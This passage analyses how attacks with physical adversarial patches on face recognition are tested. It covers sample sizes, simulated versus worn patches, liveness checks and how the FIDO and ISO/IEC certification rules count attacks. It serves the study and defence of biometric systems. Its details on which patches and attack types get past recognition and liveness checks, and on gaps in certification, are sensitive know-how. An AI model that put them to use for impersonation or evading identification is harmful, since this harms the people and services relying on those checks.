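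*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a formula for the best balance. If each person costs *c*<sub>2</sub>, each repeat costs *c*<sub>1</sub> and the total budget is *T*, then the best number of repeats *k* and people *n* are

$$k=\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{\frac{c_2}{c_1}},\qquad n=\frac{T}{c_2+k\,c_1}$$

With these figures, *k* is 3.2 and *n* is about 18. Similar values work nearly as well, so a tester might prefer 20 people with two repeats each to get a more varied group. If each wearer took only 20 minutes to prepare, the best plan would have more than 60 people with one or two repeats each.

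Each wearer contributes at most 1/ρ effective observations, where ρ is the correlation between frames of the same wearer. For a true success rate *p*, the standard error therefore can't fall below

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\rho}{n}}$$

With ten wearers, a rate near 50% and a ρ of 0.1, the 95% margin is at least 11 percentage points, however much footage is recorded. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* has a similar example from medicine. With 14 clusters and a correlation of 0.15, no cluster size is large enough to bring the margin down to 10 points.

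The required number of wearers also depends on how small a difference the test should detect. If the differences between two patches have a standard deviation of 0.05 across wearers, a paired test needs about eight wearers for an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 0.06, 24 for an advantage of 0.03, and about 50 for 0.02. Ten wearers were therefore enough to show that PadvFace improved on AdvHat, but a test of the same size would probably not detect a later method's improvement of only 0.02 over PadvFace.

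## Whether simulated faces can replace people

Filming 20 people twice each would use up the 40-hour budget above, and the result would still cover only one room and one printer. A simulated face takes almost no time to record again. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, prefer simulation to physical experiments because a simulator can cover many combinations of pose and light, gives every method exactly the same test, and is practical to use on large numbers of faces. They also require simulated results to be consistent with physical ones, which they tested with five people.

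### From a photograph to a simulated wearer

The simulator needs only one photograph of a person. An image generator turns a list of numbers *z* into a 3D face shape and a texture, the flat image of the skin that wraps around the shape. A program adjusts *z* until the rendered face *x*′ resembles the photograph *x*:

$$\min_z\;\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2^2+\lambda\|x'-x\|_1$$

Here *f* computes the embedding, so the first term keeps the identity close to the original. The second term adds up the differences between pixels, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

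The next step draws the patch onto the texture, so the patch bends with the nose and brow while the face keeps its shape. A renderer then produces pictures from set viewpoints and under set lighting, and the recognition model compares each picture with a photograph of the target identity. Zolfi and colleagues used a similar reconstruction to fit their mask pattern onto photographs before printing it.

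Yang and colleagues did not model the printer in their simulator, although they note that existing colour corrections could be added. Their protocol uses 200 people from two standard photograph collections, LFW and CelebA-HQ.

| Series | What changes | Images per person |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Head tilts up and down, from −15° to 15° | 30 |
| Yaw | Head turns left and right, from −15° to 15° | 30 |
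| Light | Light moves from −60° to 60° | 20 |
| Mixture | 6 pitch angles × 6 yaw angles × 3 light directions | 108 |

That makes 188 images per person and 37,600 in total. The published success rates for LFW correspond to whole numbers of images if 100 of the people came from LFW, so each collection seems to have supplied half of the group.

### What wide coverage can reveal

The mixture series changes pose and light together, and this can affect which method looks better. Yang and colleagues compared AdvHat, an older hat sticker, with a hat patch made by their own method, Face3DAdv, which optimises the pattern over many simulated poses and lighting conditions. These are the impersonation rates on CosFace, which was also the source model.

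| Method | Pitch | Yaw | Light | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvHat | 63% | 85% | 90% | 39% |
| Face3DAdv | 75% | 81% | 80% | 56% |

AdvHat would do better in a test where only the head turned or the lamp moved, while Face3DAdv does better when the head tilts or the changes are combined. A test that filmed a few people at a few angles could easily make either method look better.

The simulated dodging results are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues optimised eyeglass patches on ArcFace with a standard method called MIM and tested them on CosFace. Between the pitch series and the mixture series, impersonation success fell from 9% to 3%, but dodging success rose from 65% to 85%. The rise probably doesn't mean the patches got better at dodging, because a face that is both turned and unevenly lit is harder to match even without a patch. The results include no renderings without a patch,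 so the size of this effect is unknown. A simulated test needs a bare-face control as much as a filmed one does, and adding one to a simulation takes almost no extra work.

### Five wearers and one target identity

For the physical check, Yang and colleagues photographed five volunteers and used the simulator to design a pair of adversarial glasses for each. They 3D-printed the glasses and stuck them to the volunteers' faces. The volunteers then tried to reproduce specified poses and lighting while impersonating one person from LFW.

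The table compares their success rates on CosFace with the simulated LFW rates for patches both made and tested on CosFace. GenAP is Xiao and colleagues' method, which uses an image generator.

| Condition | GenAP, simulated | GenAP, worn | Face3DAdv, simulated | Face3DAdv, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 69% | 42% | 87% | 65% |
| Yaw | 95% | 54% | 98% | 69% |
| Light | 98% | 58% | 99% | 72% |

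Face3DAdv did better than GenAP in every row, both in simulation and when worn. The order of the conditions is also the same in both, with pitch the hardest and light the easiest. But the simulated rates are 23 to 41 percentage points higher than the worn ones, so they would be a poor forecast of how often the glasses work.

The simulation also understated Face3DAdv's advantage under changing light. The two methods' success rates were half a percentage point apart in simulation and 15 points apart when people wore the printed patches. Both simulated rates were close to 100%, so average similarity to the target would have been a better basis for comparison.

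Face3DAdv's lead over GenAP was larger on real faces than in simulation in all three conditions. This comparison therefore gives no sign that Face3DAdv had an unfair advantage in simulation, even though the same simulator was used in designing its patches.

The rows aren't fully comparable, however:

- Face3DAdv has two versions, and the physical results don't specify which one the volunteers wore. The table uses the version that searches through an image generator, as GenAP does. The other version, which optimises pixels directly, scored 85%, 98% and 97% in simulation, so under changing light it came slightly behind GenAP.
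- The account of the physical test names CosFace as the tested model but doesn't name the source model. If the researchers made the glasses on ArcFace, the matching simulated rates would be 28%, 38% and 41% for GenAP and 32%, 42% and 47% for Face3DAdv. The simulator would then have underestimated the attack.
- The simulated rates average over about 100 people, while the five volunteers shared one target. If that person was unusually hard to impersonate, all the worn rates would be too low.
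- People can't hold a pose as exactly as a renderer can, and the number of frames per volunteer isn't reported.

The rates for worn patches are fairly close to the simulated mixture rates, which were 48% for GenAP and 72% for Face3DAdv, perhaps because people who try to change only one angle also change the others a little. But losses in printing could lower the rates by a similar amount, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

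With only five wearers, it is also very uncertain which method is better. Even if Face3DAdv did better for all five, counting wins as in the PadvFace comparison would give *p* = 0.06. The test supports the simulator's ranking of the two methods, but not the stronger conclusion that the simulator approximates physical performance well.

The researchers could have run a better check by simulating the same five volunteers with the same target, since they had already reconstructed all five volunteers' faces to design their glasses. Any remaining gap would then have come from printing, fit and filming, not from the choice of people.

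### A liveness check that changes the comparison

Yang and colleagues also sent attack images to a commercial liveness service, which accepted 85.52% of those made with Face3DAdv and 5.11% of those made with GenAP. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the 3D patch, which follows the face and hardly changes its depth. It isn't clear whether the service received photographs of the volunteers or rendered images, or whether the GenAP glasses were flat. If the glasses were flat, the comparison tests their shape as well as their pattern.

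The result could matter more than the recognition rates. If the same images went through both tests and an attack had to pass both, GenAP would succeed at most 5% of the time. Face3DAdv would succeed between 58% and 72% of the time under changing light, depending on how much the two kinds of failure overlap. A simulator that tests only the recognition model would miss nearly all of this difference.

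*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023), a follow-up with the same first author, tested 3D-printed face coverings on 50 pairs of wearer and target. Four commercial liveness services each accepted between 41 and 48 of the 50, but one complete device, which also had to recognise the target, accepted only 23.

### Painted faces and an image model

*Adversarial Camouflage* (March 2026) allows a closer comparison because it tested the same three face-paint patterns on ten recognition models, both in simulation and on people. For the simulation, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 the pattern, a photograph of a face, and a rough blend of the two, and it returned a realistic picture of the person wearing the paint. They did this for 92 photographs of 32 people.

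The researchers first had the image model regenerate the photographs without any pattern. The recognition models still matched 98% to 100% of these to the right person, so regeneration alone didn't make the faces unrecognizable. The image model could still change the face more when it also has to add paint.

For the physical test, three painters took five to ten minutes to apply each pattern. The researchers took 1,120 photographs of the 20 participants over two days, in five poses and at two distances. People who normally wear glasses posed with and without them.

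The table shows the share of photographs matched to the right person, first in simulation and then on painted faces. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The stripes, unlike the chevrons, use a restricted range of colours.

| Model | Random pattern | Stripes | Chevrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (CASIA) | 84% / 90% | 62% / 62% | 4% / 55% |
| FaceNet (VGGFace2) | 86% / 91% | 50% / 62% | 16% / 49% |
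| SFace | 89% / 90% | 60% / 68% | 4% / 68% |
| IDiff-Face | 84% / 91% | 72% / 78% | 37% / 79% |
| IResNet50 | 90% / 96% | 78% / 83% | 31% / 80% |
| IResNet18 | 89% / 99% | 65% / 97% | 17% / 97% |
| IResNet100 | 76% / 98% | 48% / 96% | 12% / 95% |
| SwinFace | 92% / 99% | 86% / 97% | 49% / 94% |
| TransFace | 95% / 97% | 91% / 91% | 50% / 91% |
| EdgeFace | 94% / 98% | 81% / 95% | 44% / 94% |
| Average | 88% / 95% | 69% / 83% | 26% / 80% |

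The simulation overstated the attack's effect in all 30 combinations, sometimes by less than a point. In both tests, chevrons were the strongest pattern on average and the random pattern was the weakest. With only three patterns, though, a random guess at the order would be right one time in six.

A pattern that ranks far ahead in simulation can have almost no advantage on painted faces, as the two optimised patterns show. In simulation, accuracy was 43 points lower with chevrons than with stripes. On painted faces it was only 2.6 points lower, and stripes were slightly stronger against three of the ten models.

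No single correction factor would make the simulated error rates match the real ones, because the simulated rate was 2.4 times the real one for the random pattern, 1.8 times for stripes and 3.7 times for chevrons.

The photographs of the painted faces were sharp and evenly lit, which probably explains part of the gap, but easier photographs should have improved accuracy with both patterns. On one FaceNet model, accuracy with stripes was 62% in both tests, while accuracy with chevrons rose from 4% on simulated faces to 55% on painted ones. Something about the simulated chevrons must have been wrong for that model. The image model may have changed more of the face than the paint did, or the painters may have drawn the pattern differently.

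The two tests also used different people and different thresholds. Editing the 20 participants' bare-face photographs and comparing the results with the photographs of their painted faces would have removed both differences.

Agreement between two simulations is weak evidence that either one predicts results on real faces. Before using the image model, the researchers had blended the patterns onto photographs with ordinary software and scored four models. With chevrons, the four models' average accuracy was 29% on those blends, 30% on the image model's pictures, and 76% on painted faces. Both simulations underestimated accuracy on painted faces by more than 45 points, even though the image model's pictures were more realistic than the blends.

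Simulation wasn't especially fast in this case, because the web service allowed at most 92 images per day. Eight simulated patterns and a control would take nine days if each used all 92 photographs. The test also isn't fully repeatable, because OpenAI didn't disclose the exact version of the image generator behind the service, and the researchers couldn't get the same quality through its programming interface.

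### Photographing the sticker without the wearer

A third approach uses a real printer and camera but no wearer. Hu and Xu (2025), in *Incomplete Physical Adversarial Attack on Face Recognition*, printed a grey forehead sticker, photographed it on its own, and pasted the photograph into a picture of a face. The sticker image therefore includes real printing and camera errors, but not the exact bend of a worn sticker, the shadow of a fringe, or the effect of a moving head.

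They tested the method on 25 volunteers aged 16 to 60, with four target photographs and four recognition models. For each volunteer, they measured similarity to the target with the original digital sticker, with the inserted photograph, and with the sticker actually worn. They report mean squared differences between these scores. The table gives the square roots, which show the typical difference on the similarity scale.

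| Model | Digital and worn | Inserted and worn | Digital and inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| FaceNet | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| ArcFace | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| MobileFace | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Inserting a photographed sticker was clearly better than using the digital file, cutting the typical error by at least half on every model. This suggests that printing and photographing cause much of the loss. On every model except VGGFace, the scores for inserted stickers were closer to the digital scores than those for worn stickers were. So insertion probably still makes an attack look a little too strong, although squared differences don't show the direction of the error.

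An error of 0.07 for one person is still large, since PadvFace's average advantage over AdvHat was 0.06 to 0.07. Averaging over 25 people would remove most of the random error, leaving about 0.014 on ArcFace, but it would not remove an error that affects every face alike.

Hu and Xu describe the inserted and worn attacks as 81.13% similar, which is easy to misread as a rate of agreement. They took the inverse of each mean squared difference and divided the inverse for inserted and worn stickers by the sum of all three. For FaceNet, this gives

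$$\frac{1/0.0064}{1/0.0064+1/0.0694+1/0.0457}\approx0.81$$

If the two differences involving the digital sticker doubled, the result would rise to 90%, even though the inserted stickers would predict the worn ones no better. The figure is also the highest of the four models, compared with 58% for ArcFace.

The method is useful for tests that a person couldn't do, such as reapplying a sticker 400 times while keeping the same expression. Hu and Xu moved one sticker to 400 positions on one face and scored every version on VGGFace. Similarity to the target ranged from 0.486 to 0.589, and moving the sticker up or down mattered more than moving it sideways. But the result comes from one face, and the whole range is less than twice the method's typical error on VGGFace, so the best few positions would need to be tested on real foreheads.

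Hu and Xu's argument about sample size is weaker. They write that a success rate based on ten people has an error of 10%, and that 100 people would reduce it to 1%. Those figures are how much one person's result changes the rate, and the sampling error is larger. If half of the wearers succeed, the exact 95% confidence interval is 19% to 81% for ten people and about 40% to 60% for 100. Adding simulated faces narrows the interval around the simulated rate, which may be far from the rate for real people.

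Other researchers have replaced people with simulated faces without directly checking the substitution. *Ghost Attack* (2026) used faces photographed from a laptop screen and concluded that human subjects would not have changed its main findings. Its reason was that recognition systems handled the rephotographed faces well.

### Ranking patches and estimating risk

Simulation can identify the best patch even if every success rate it produces is wrong. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) relied on the same distinction when testing robots in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They wanted their simulator to preserve the relative performance of different control programs, even if it didn't reproduce each robot's behaviour exactly.

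They measured success in two ways. Pearson correlation shows how closely simulated and real results follow a straight line. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how much the ranking mistakes matter. If item *i* has real performance *R*<sub>i</sub>, then

$$\mathrm{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\;|R_i-R_j|\,v_{ij}$$

where *v*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if the simulator puts *i* and *j* in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise. Swapping two items that are almost equal in reality adds little, while swapping a very good one and a very bad one adds a lot. An ordinary rank correlation treats both mistakes alike.

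When the face-paint results are averaged over the models, MMRV for the three patterns is zero because their order is correct. For the ten models tested with chevrons, MMRV is about 0.19, which means that, on average, a model's worst ranking mistake involves a real difference of 19 points. The Pearson correlation is 0.55 and the rank correlation only 0.38.

IResNet18 and IResNet100 account for most of the mismatch between how the models rank in simulation and on painted faces. Without them, the rank correlation would be 0.81. In simulation, IResNet100 was 12% accurate against chevrons, compared with 16% for one of the FaceNet models. On painted faces, IResNet100 recognised 95% of photographs and the same FaceNet model recognised 49%, so a buyer who used the simulation to choose a robust model could have rejected one of the best. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes the order of patterns and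 models as generally preserved, which is more accurate for the patterns than for the models.

The evidence so far supports different uses for each substitute:

| Substitute | Ranking | Screening | Absolute success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D rendering | Some support, from one comparison of two methods | Finding poses and lights worth filming | 23 to 41 points too high in the likeliest comparison |
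| Image-model editing | Separated optimised patterns from a random one, but exaggerated the gap between the optimised ones | Choosing a varied set of patterns to paint | Error rate 7 to 54 points too high on average |
| Inserted sticker photograph | Promising for average differences, but not tested on competing patches | Comparing positions or prints | Not checked as a success rate |

A screen on a cardboard figure can also rank patterns under fixed geometry, but it replaces both the wearer and the print.

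Screening in simulation can reject patches that would work in front of a real camera, and the mistake goes unnoticed because nobody films the rejected patches. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), the simulator found about two thirds of the changes that made a real robot leave its permitted area, but 28 others had looked harmless in simulation. A tester of patches could guard against this by printing a few of the simulator's low-ranked patterns along with its highest-ranked ones.

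A patch's failure in simulation therefore doesn't prove that a system is safe. Simulation also doesn't always overstate an attack's strength. Kaznacheev and colleagues' forehead patch scored higher on FaceNet when worn than in the digital test, although the two tests defined success differently.

### Checking a simulator against people

The most useful validation compares each person with a simulation of that same person. A tester photographs someone without a patch, simulates the patch on that photograph, and then films the person wearing it. The target, reference photograph, threshold, face-cropping software and angles stay the same. The tester also includes a blank patch and a bare face in both the simulated and filmed tests.

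The patterns should include weak, moderate and strong ones. Chance alone would produce the correct order once in 120 tries with five patterns, compared with once in six with three. The tester should also finalize the simulator's settings before filming. If someone adjusts the simulated printer until the simulator's scores match those of ten wearers, the next check should use new wearers and patterns.

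It also helps to compare simulated and real results under each capture condition. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) judges robot simulators partly by whether the same kinds of disturbance cause failures in simulation and reality. A patch simulator might rank patterns correctly under frontal light but incorrectly when the lamp is moved to the side.

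Paired results can also correct an absolute rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combined many simulated trials with a small number of real ones. Applied to patches, let *f*<sub>i</sub> be the simulated success rate for person *i* and *Y*<sub>i</sub> the rate when that person wears the patch. If *n* people do both and another *N* people appear only in simulation, the corrected estimate is

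$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{i=n+1}^{n+N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

Suppose a patch succeeds in 85% of images of 300 simulated people. Twelve other people wear the printed patch, and it succeeds on average 60% of the time when they are filmed and 88% of the time when they are simulated. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 28 points for these twelve, so the corrected estimate for the 300 is 57%.

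This removes the simulator's average bias, but it improves precision only if the simulator can tell which people are easier to attack. Let σ<sub>f</sub> be the standard deviation of the simulated rates and σ<sub>D</sub> that of the differences *Y*<sub>i</sub> − *f*<sub>i</sub>. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_D^2}{n}}$$

If real and simulated rates both vary between people by 20 points, with a correlation of 0.8, the standard error in this example is 3.8 points. Filming alone would need about 27 wearers to match that. At a correlation of 0.5, adding the simulation would not make the estimate more precise, and below 0.5 it would make it less precise.

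Badithela and colleagues' robot results follow the same pattern. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated scores, they needed over 25% fewer real trials. At 0.59, they needed over 20% fewer. When the correlation was about −0.05, the simulations didn't help. Neither Yang and colleagues nor *Adversarial Camouflage* reports this correlation across people, so we can't tell how many fewer wearers a test would need if it also used their simulators.

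Some of the mismatch in a single pair is noise. Badithela and colleagues reduced it by averaging 20 simulated starting positions around each real one. A patch tester could similarly average over small shifts and rotations of the simulated patch, since a sticker's position on a forehead can't be predicted to the millimetre.

The correction also requires the wearers and the simulated people to come from the same population. Results from twelve office workers can't correct a rate for 300 celebrities if the two groups' photographs, ages or hairstyles differ in ways that affect how well the patch works. The simplest solution is to simulate everyone who agrees to take part, then choose the twelve wearers from that group at random.

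## How biometric security standards count attacks

Simulation can help choose patches, but only a test on a working system shows how often the system would accept someone wearing one. Security laboratories already run such tests with other disguises. In presentation attack testing, they present fake or altered faces to a complete system, including the camera, and count how often it accepts them.

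The current edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines the attacks and the error rates. ISO/IEC 19795-1 (2021) covers biometric tests in general, including how to choose test subjects, record failures and estimate uncertainty. Certification programmes add pass limits, such as those in *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that works on replacing passwords.

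### Species, transactions and error rates

A presentation attack is an attempt to interfere with the system's operation through what is presented to the camera. The object used, such as a mask or a printed photograph, is called an attack instrument. The standards group instruments that are made the same way but copy different people into one attack type, called a species. For example, 15 paper masks of 15 people, all made from the same recipe, are one species. The FIDO Alliance defines species narrowly. It counts photographs from two printer models as two species, and photographs with the eyes cut out as another.

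FIDO's rules define an attempt as one capture and comparison, and a transaction as one or more attempts that end in a single accept or reject decision. In patch tests, an attempt means one complete presentation with one decision, which is equivalent to a FIDO transaction. ISO/IEC allow an attack presentation to be either an attempt or a transaction, so testers have to state which one they counted when they publish a rate.

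The standards call a liveness check presentation attack detection. Three error rates matter most:

- attack presentation classification error rate (APCER): the share of attacks with one species that the liveness check takes for genuine faces
- bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER): the share of genuine presentations that the liveness check takes for attacks
- impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR): the share of impersonation attacks with one species that the whole system accepts

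Suppose a laboratory makes *n*<sub>k</sub> attack presentations with species *k*. The liveness check passes *e*<sub>k</sub> of them, and the whole system accepts *a*<sub>k</sub>. The laboratory also makes *g* genuine presentations, and the liveness check flags *f* of those. Then

$$\mathrm{APCER}_k=\frac{e_k}{n_k},\qquad \mathrm{BPCER}=\frac{f}{g},\qquad \mathrm{IAPAR}_k=\frac{a_k}{n_k}$$

If the liveness check passes 30 of 100 masks and 12 of those also match the target identity, APCER is 30% and IAPAR is 12%.

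A system could reach an IAPAR of zero by rejecting everyone, so the 2023 edition added a measure that sums IAPAR and the false reject rate at a fixed threshold. A system with an IAPAR of 2% that rejects 10% of genuine users scores 12%. One with an IAPAR of 5% that rejects 3% scores 8%, which is better.

Dodging has its own measure, the concealer attack presentation reject rate. It counts every rejection by the whole system, so a liveness alarm raises it just as a low similarity score does. That makes sense when someone is being pressured to unlock a phone and wants it to refuse, but an alarm at a surveillance camera would draw attention to the person trying to avoid recognition. FIDO's attack limits cover only impersonation, so a dodging patch that worked every time wouldn't affect a product's result.

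### One success in 100 and 20 in 100

Suppose a laboratory tests two attack species with 100 presentations each, and the system accepts 1 attack with species A and 20 with species B. The average acceptance rate is 21 of 200, or 10.5%, and the worst-case rate is 20%. If the limit were 15%, the system would pass on the average rate but fail on the worst-case rate.

The average also depends on which other species the laboratory tests. Adding eight species that never succeed lowers it to 21 of 1,000, or 2.1%, although the system is no harder to fool. An attacker who knows about B will use it every time and, with five independent tries, has a 67% chance of getting in, compared with 5% for an attacker who has only A.

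ISO/IEC therefore rate each species separately and define a worst-case figure:

$$\mathrm{IAPAR}_{AP}=\max_{k\in AP}\ \mathrm{IAPAR}_k$$

Here *AP* is the set of species at a given attack potential, a measure of the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. Without that restriction, a simple office door lock would fail the evaluation because of a mask that takes experts a month to make.

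The standard illustrates the choice with two systems and ten species. One system detects every attack with nine species and none with the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The other detects 85% of attacks with each species. The first has the better average, but anyone who discovers the tenth species can get past it every time. It would be the better choice only if attackers could not use that species.

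The worst-case rate tends to be too high because it is the highest of several noisy measurements. Suppose a system's true rate is 5% for each of 14 species, and a laboratory makes 150 independent presentations of each. The chance that all 14 measured rates stay at or below 7% is about 14%. Vendors who want to pass reliably therefore need true rates well below the limit, and FIDO assumes they aim for this.

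### Fifteen people and 14 species

The FIDO Alliance certifies the biometric part of devices that log people in, and services that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. For both, an accredited laboratory enrols 15 people and makes one instrument of each of 14 species for every person. It presents each instrument in ten transactions, which gives 150 transactions per species and 2,100 in total.

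| Certification | Limit for each species | Limit across all species |
|---|---|---|
| Login device, BioLevels 1 and 1+ | 15% (22 of 150) | None |
| Login device, BioLevels 2 and 2+ | 7% (10 of 150) | None |
| Identity document service | 7% (10 of 150) | 4% (84 of 2,100) |

The last row combines both approaches. A system fails if it has a serious weakness against any one species, or if it is slightly weak against all of them and exceeds the overall limit. Ten successes with every species would be within the limit for each species but would total 140, far above the overall limit of 84.

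For ordinary errors, FIDO takes its statistics from ISO/IEC 19795-1. The upper limit of an 80% confidence interval, not just the measured rate, has to meet the target. The laboratory calculates this limit with a bootstrap that samples people first, then transactions within each person. If there are no errors, the upper limit is about 1.61/*n*, by the same reasoning that gives 3/*n* at 95% confidence.

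FIDO treats repeated measurements differently when it sets *n* for the two error rates. In the smallest permitted test, 25 people make ten genuine transactions each. For false rejects, FIDO sets *n* to 25, which gives an upper limit of 6.4%. For false accepts, it sets *n* to 300, the number of pairs that 25 people can form, which gives an upper limit of 0.54%. The first calculation is cautious, but the second treats the pairs as independent even though each person appears in 24 of them. The strictest levels require 245 people and a false accept rate below 1 in 10,000.

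The attack limits apply to the measured rate, with no allowance for uncertainty. The laboratory uses each of the 15 instruments ten times, so the 150 presentations aren't independent. If they were, ten successes would have an exact 95% interval of about 3% to 12%. If one instrument works every time and the others never do, the result is 10 of 150, or 6.7%, and the system passes the 7% limit even though an attacker could impersonate one of the 15 people at will.

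Public certificates don't show this kind of detail. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists an impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) of 0.00% for iProov's Dynamic Liveness. Even if an attack species fails on all 15 people tested, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of people it could work on is 18%.

Another FIDO Alliance certificate gives an IAPAR of 1.76%. This is probably an average over all species, because it matches 37 successes in 2,100 transactions but no whole number of successes in the 150 transactions for a single species. The most successful species could have had anywhere from 3 to 10 successes, or 2% to 6.7%. The laboratory reports the most successful species to the vendor, but only the vendor may share that report with outsiders.

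### NIST's archived images

NIST's evaluation covers only the liveness check, so its results are APCER and BPCER, not the rate at which a complete system would let an attacker in. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, ran 82 algorithms from 45 developers on photographs and videos that NIST had kept private. The algorithms worked from ordinary images alone, without depth measurements, infrared light, changes in lighting or prompts for the person to turn.

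NIST used nine attack types to test algorithms on two tasks: detecting people trying to look like someone else and detecting people trying to avoid recognition. Several developers' algorithms were good at detecting printed or replayed photographs, protective face masks and flexible silicone masks. Some other attack types produced high error rates with every algorithm. Averaging the results over all nine types would have partly hidden those high rates.

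NIST didn't identify several of the nine attack types. According to ID Tech's *Aware Outperforms in NIST's FATE Presentation Attack Program*, this was to discourage developers from tuning their software to particular attacks. Descriptions of all nine were publicly available somewhere, so developers could in principle have prepared for them. Outsiders can't tell whether the undisclosed types included an optimised patch.

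### Where a printed patch fits

A worn patch meets the definition of a presentation attack because the wearer presents an altered face to the camera to change the result. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (Fitzsimmons and Czajka, 2026) lists adversarial glasses and patches projected onto faces among the known attack instruments.

The ISO/IEC standard covers only attacks at the capture device, so a patch that exists only in an image file doesn't count. Sending an altered image directly to the software is an injection attack. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* describes work on a separate standard for such attacks.

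Deciding what counts as one species of patch is harder. The production method includes the source model and the optimisation program as well as the printer and the paper. If every combination counts as a separate species, four source models, three wearable items and two printers make 24 species. At 150 presentations each, testing them would take 3,600 presentations, more than FIDO's whole test.

The 15 people in a FIDO test are the targets being impersonated, not the people wearing the masks or patches. The wearer's face may matter little under a full paper mask, but a patch leaves most of that face visible, and its effect depends on both the wearer and the target. If one laboratory employee wore patches for all 15 targets, the result would cover a range of targets but only one wearer.

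The FIDO Alliance's list of example attack species for faces does not include optimised patches. Level A, the simplest, includes printed photographs, photographs on screens and videos animated by software from a single photograph. Level B adds real videos, paper masks and more elaborate animations. Level C includes silicone masks and 3D-printed faces, but certification tests only Levels A and B.

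But the list isn't exhaustive. Laboratories choose the species, with FIDO's approval, and must tailor four of the eight Level B species to the product's technology. A laboratory could propose a patch that takes a skilled person less than a week to make. Neither FIDO nor NIST has published results that identify an optimised patch as one of the attacks, so there is no official success rate to compare with the rates in research papers.

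FIDO's quality check could also misjudge patches. Before using an instrument, the laboratory has to confirm that the instrument is good enough to match the target, for example by trying it on another recognition system with the liveness check turned off. A good photograph should match on most systems, but a patch may work on one model and fail on another. The check could therefore reject a patch that would have fooled the product, or approve one that works only on the laboratory's own system.

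### From a model's score to an accepted face

A patch can fail in a complete system before the recognition model computes an embedding. Let *q* be the share of presentations in which the system captures a usable face, *l* the share of those that pass the liveness check, and *m* the share of the remainder that match the target. Then

$$\mathrm{IAPAR}=q\,l\,m$$

If the shares are 90%, 50% and 60%, the system accepts 27% of presentations. A test of the embedding model alone is meant to estimate roughly the last share, but its result may differ because faces that pass a liveness check aren't a random sample. For example, bold patterns might match more often but also trigger more alarms. Two patches can also differ more in how they perform against the liveness check than against the recognition model, as Face3DAdv and GenAP did in Yang and colleagues' comparison.

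Tests of a model alone should therefore use different measures. Fitzsimmons and Czajka studied interference with a phone's camera and reported how often faces failed to match at fixed false match rates. They avoided APCER and BPCER because they weren't testing a liveness check.

The FIDO Alliance's rules also specify several details that patch researchers often leave out. The vendor sets the threshold, and the same threshold applies when measuring false accepts, false rejects and attacks, so a laboratory can't copy one from another paper or choose a convenient one afterwards. An attack that the system fails to capture stays in the denominator and counts as unsuccessful. If none of a genuine user's attempts in a transaction produces a usable capture, the transaction counts as a false reject.

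A transaction may include several captures, normally within 30 seconds. The system decides how to combine the images, so the result reflects the product's own decision rule.

A success rate per transaction doesn't show what happens when an attacker tries again. FIDO recommends turning off retry limits during testing, because the laboratory needs ten transactions with every instrument. In use, an identity document service may allow at most five. If each transaction succeeds independently with a probability of 7%, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 30%. But if the instrument always works on 7% of targets and never on the rest, the chance stays at 7%. Both cases can produce the same certified rate, so it helps to know how the successes were distributed among the 15 people.

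Testing only the model still has an advantage, because a similarity score shows how close a failed patch came to the threshold. A transaction returns only accept or reject, which doesn't show whether the patch triggered the liveness check.

### A patch at enrolment

*UniID* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests an attack that doesn't fit FIDO's procedure. An insider wears a patch only once, while enrolling. The patch is meant to make the stored reference resemble several people, so that accomplices can later pass as the insider without wearing one. The insider also has to remain recognisable without the patch.

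The researchers recruited 20 volunteers, 15 men and 5 women aged 20 to 30, and tested two commercial recognition products, Face++ and ArcSoft. An attack counted as successful only if every accomplice matched the insider's stored reference. The table compares these results with digital tests on the same products.

| Accomplices | Face++, digital | Face++, worn | ArcSoft, digital | ArcSoft, worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
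| One | 81% | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Two | 45% | 41% | 27% | 47% |
| Three | 20% | 2% or less | 12% | 2% or less |

With one accomplice, worn patches worked about as well as digital ones, and with two they worked better on ArcSoft. With three, the attack almost never worked. If two accomplices each had an independent 87% chance on Face++, both would succeed 76% of the time. The actual rate was 41%, which suggests that fitting a second person into the same reference makes the patch less effective.

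The study's best-known figure, a maximum of 79% against unfamiliar systems with two accomplices, comes from a digital test on an open model called ArcFace-18. The figures for both commercial products with two accomplices were much lower.

The success rate here also depends on the unit counted. With two accomplices, the researchers report success in 71% of consecutive frames on Face++ and 62% on ArcSoft, compared with 41% and 47% of complete attacks. Room lighting had an even larger effect, with success rates ranging from over 80% to about 10%.

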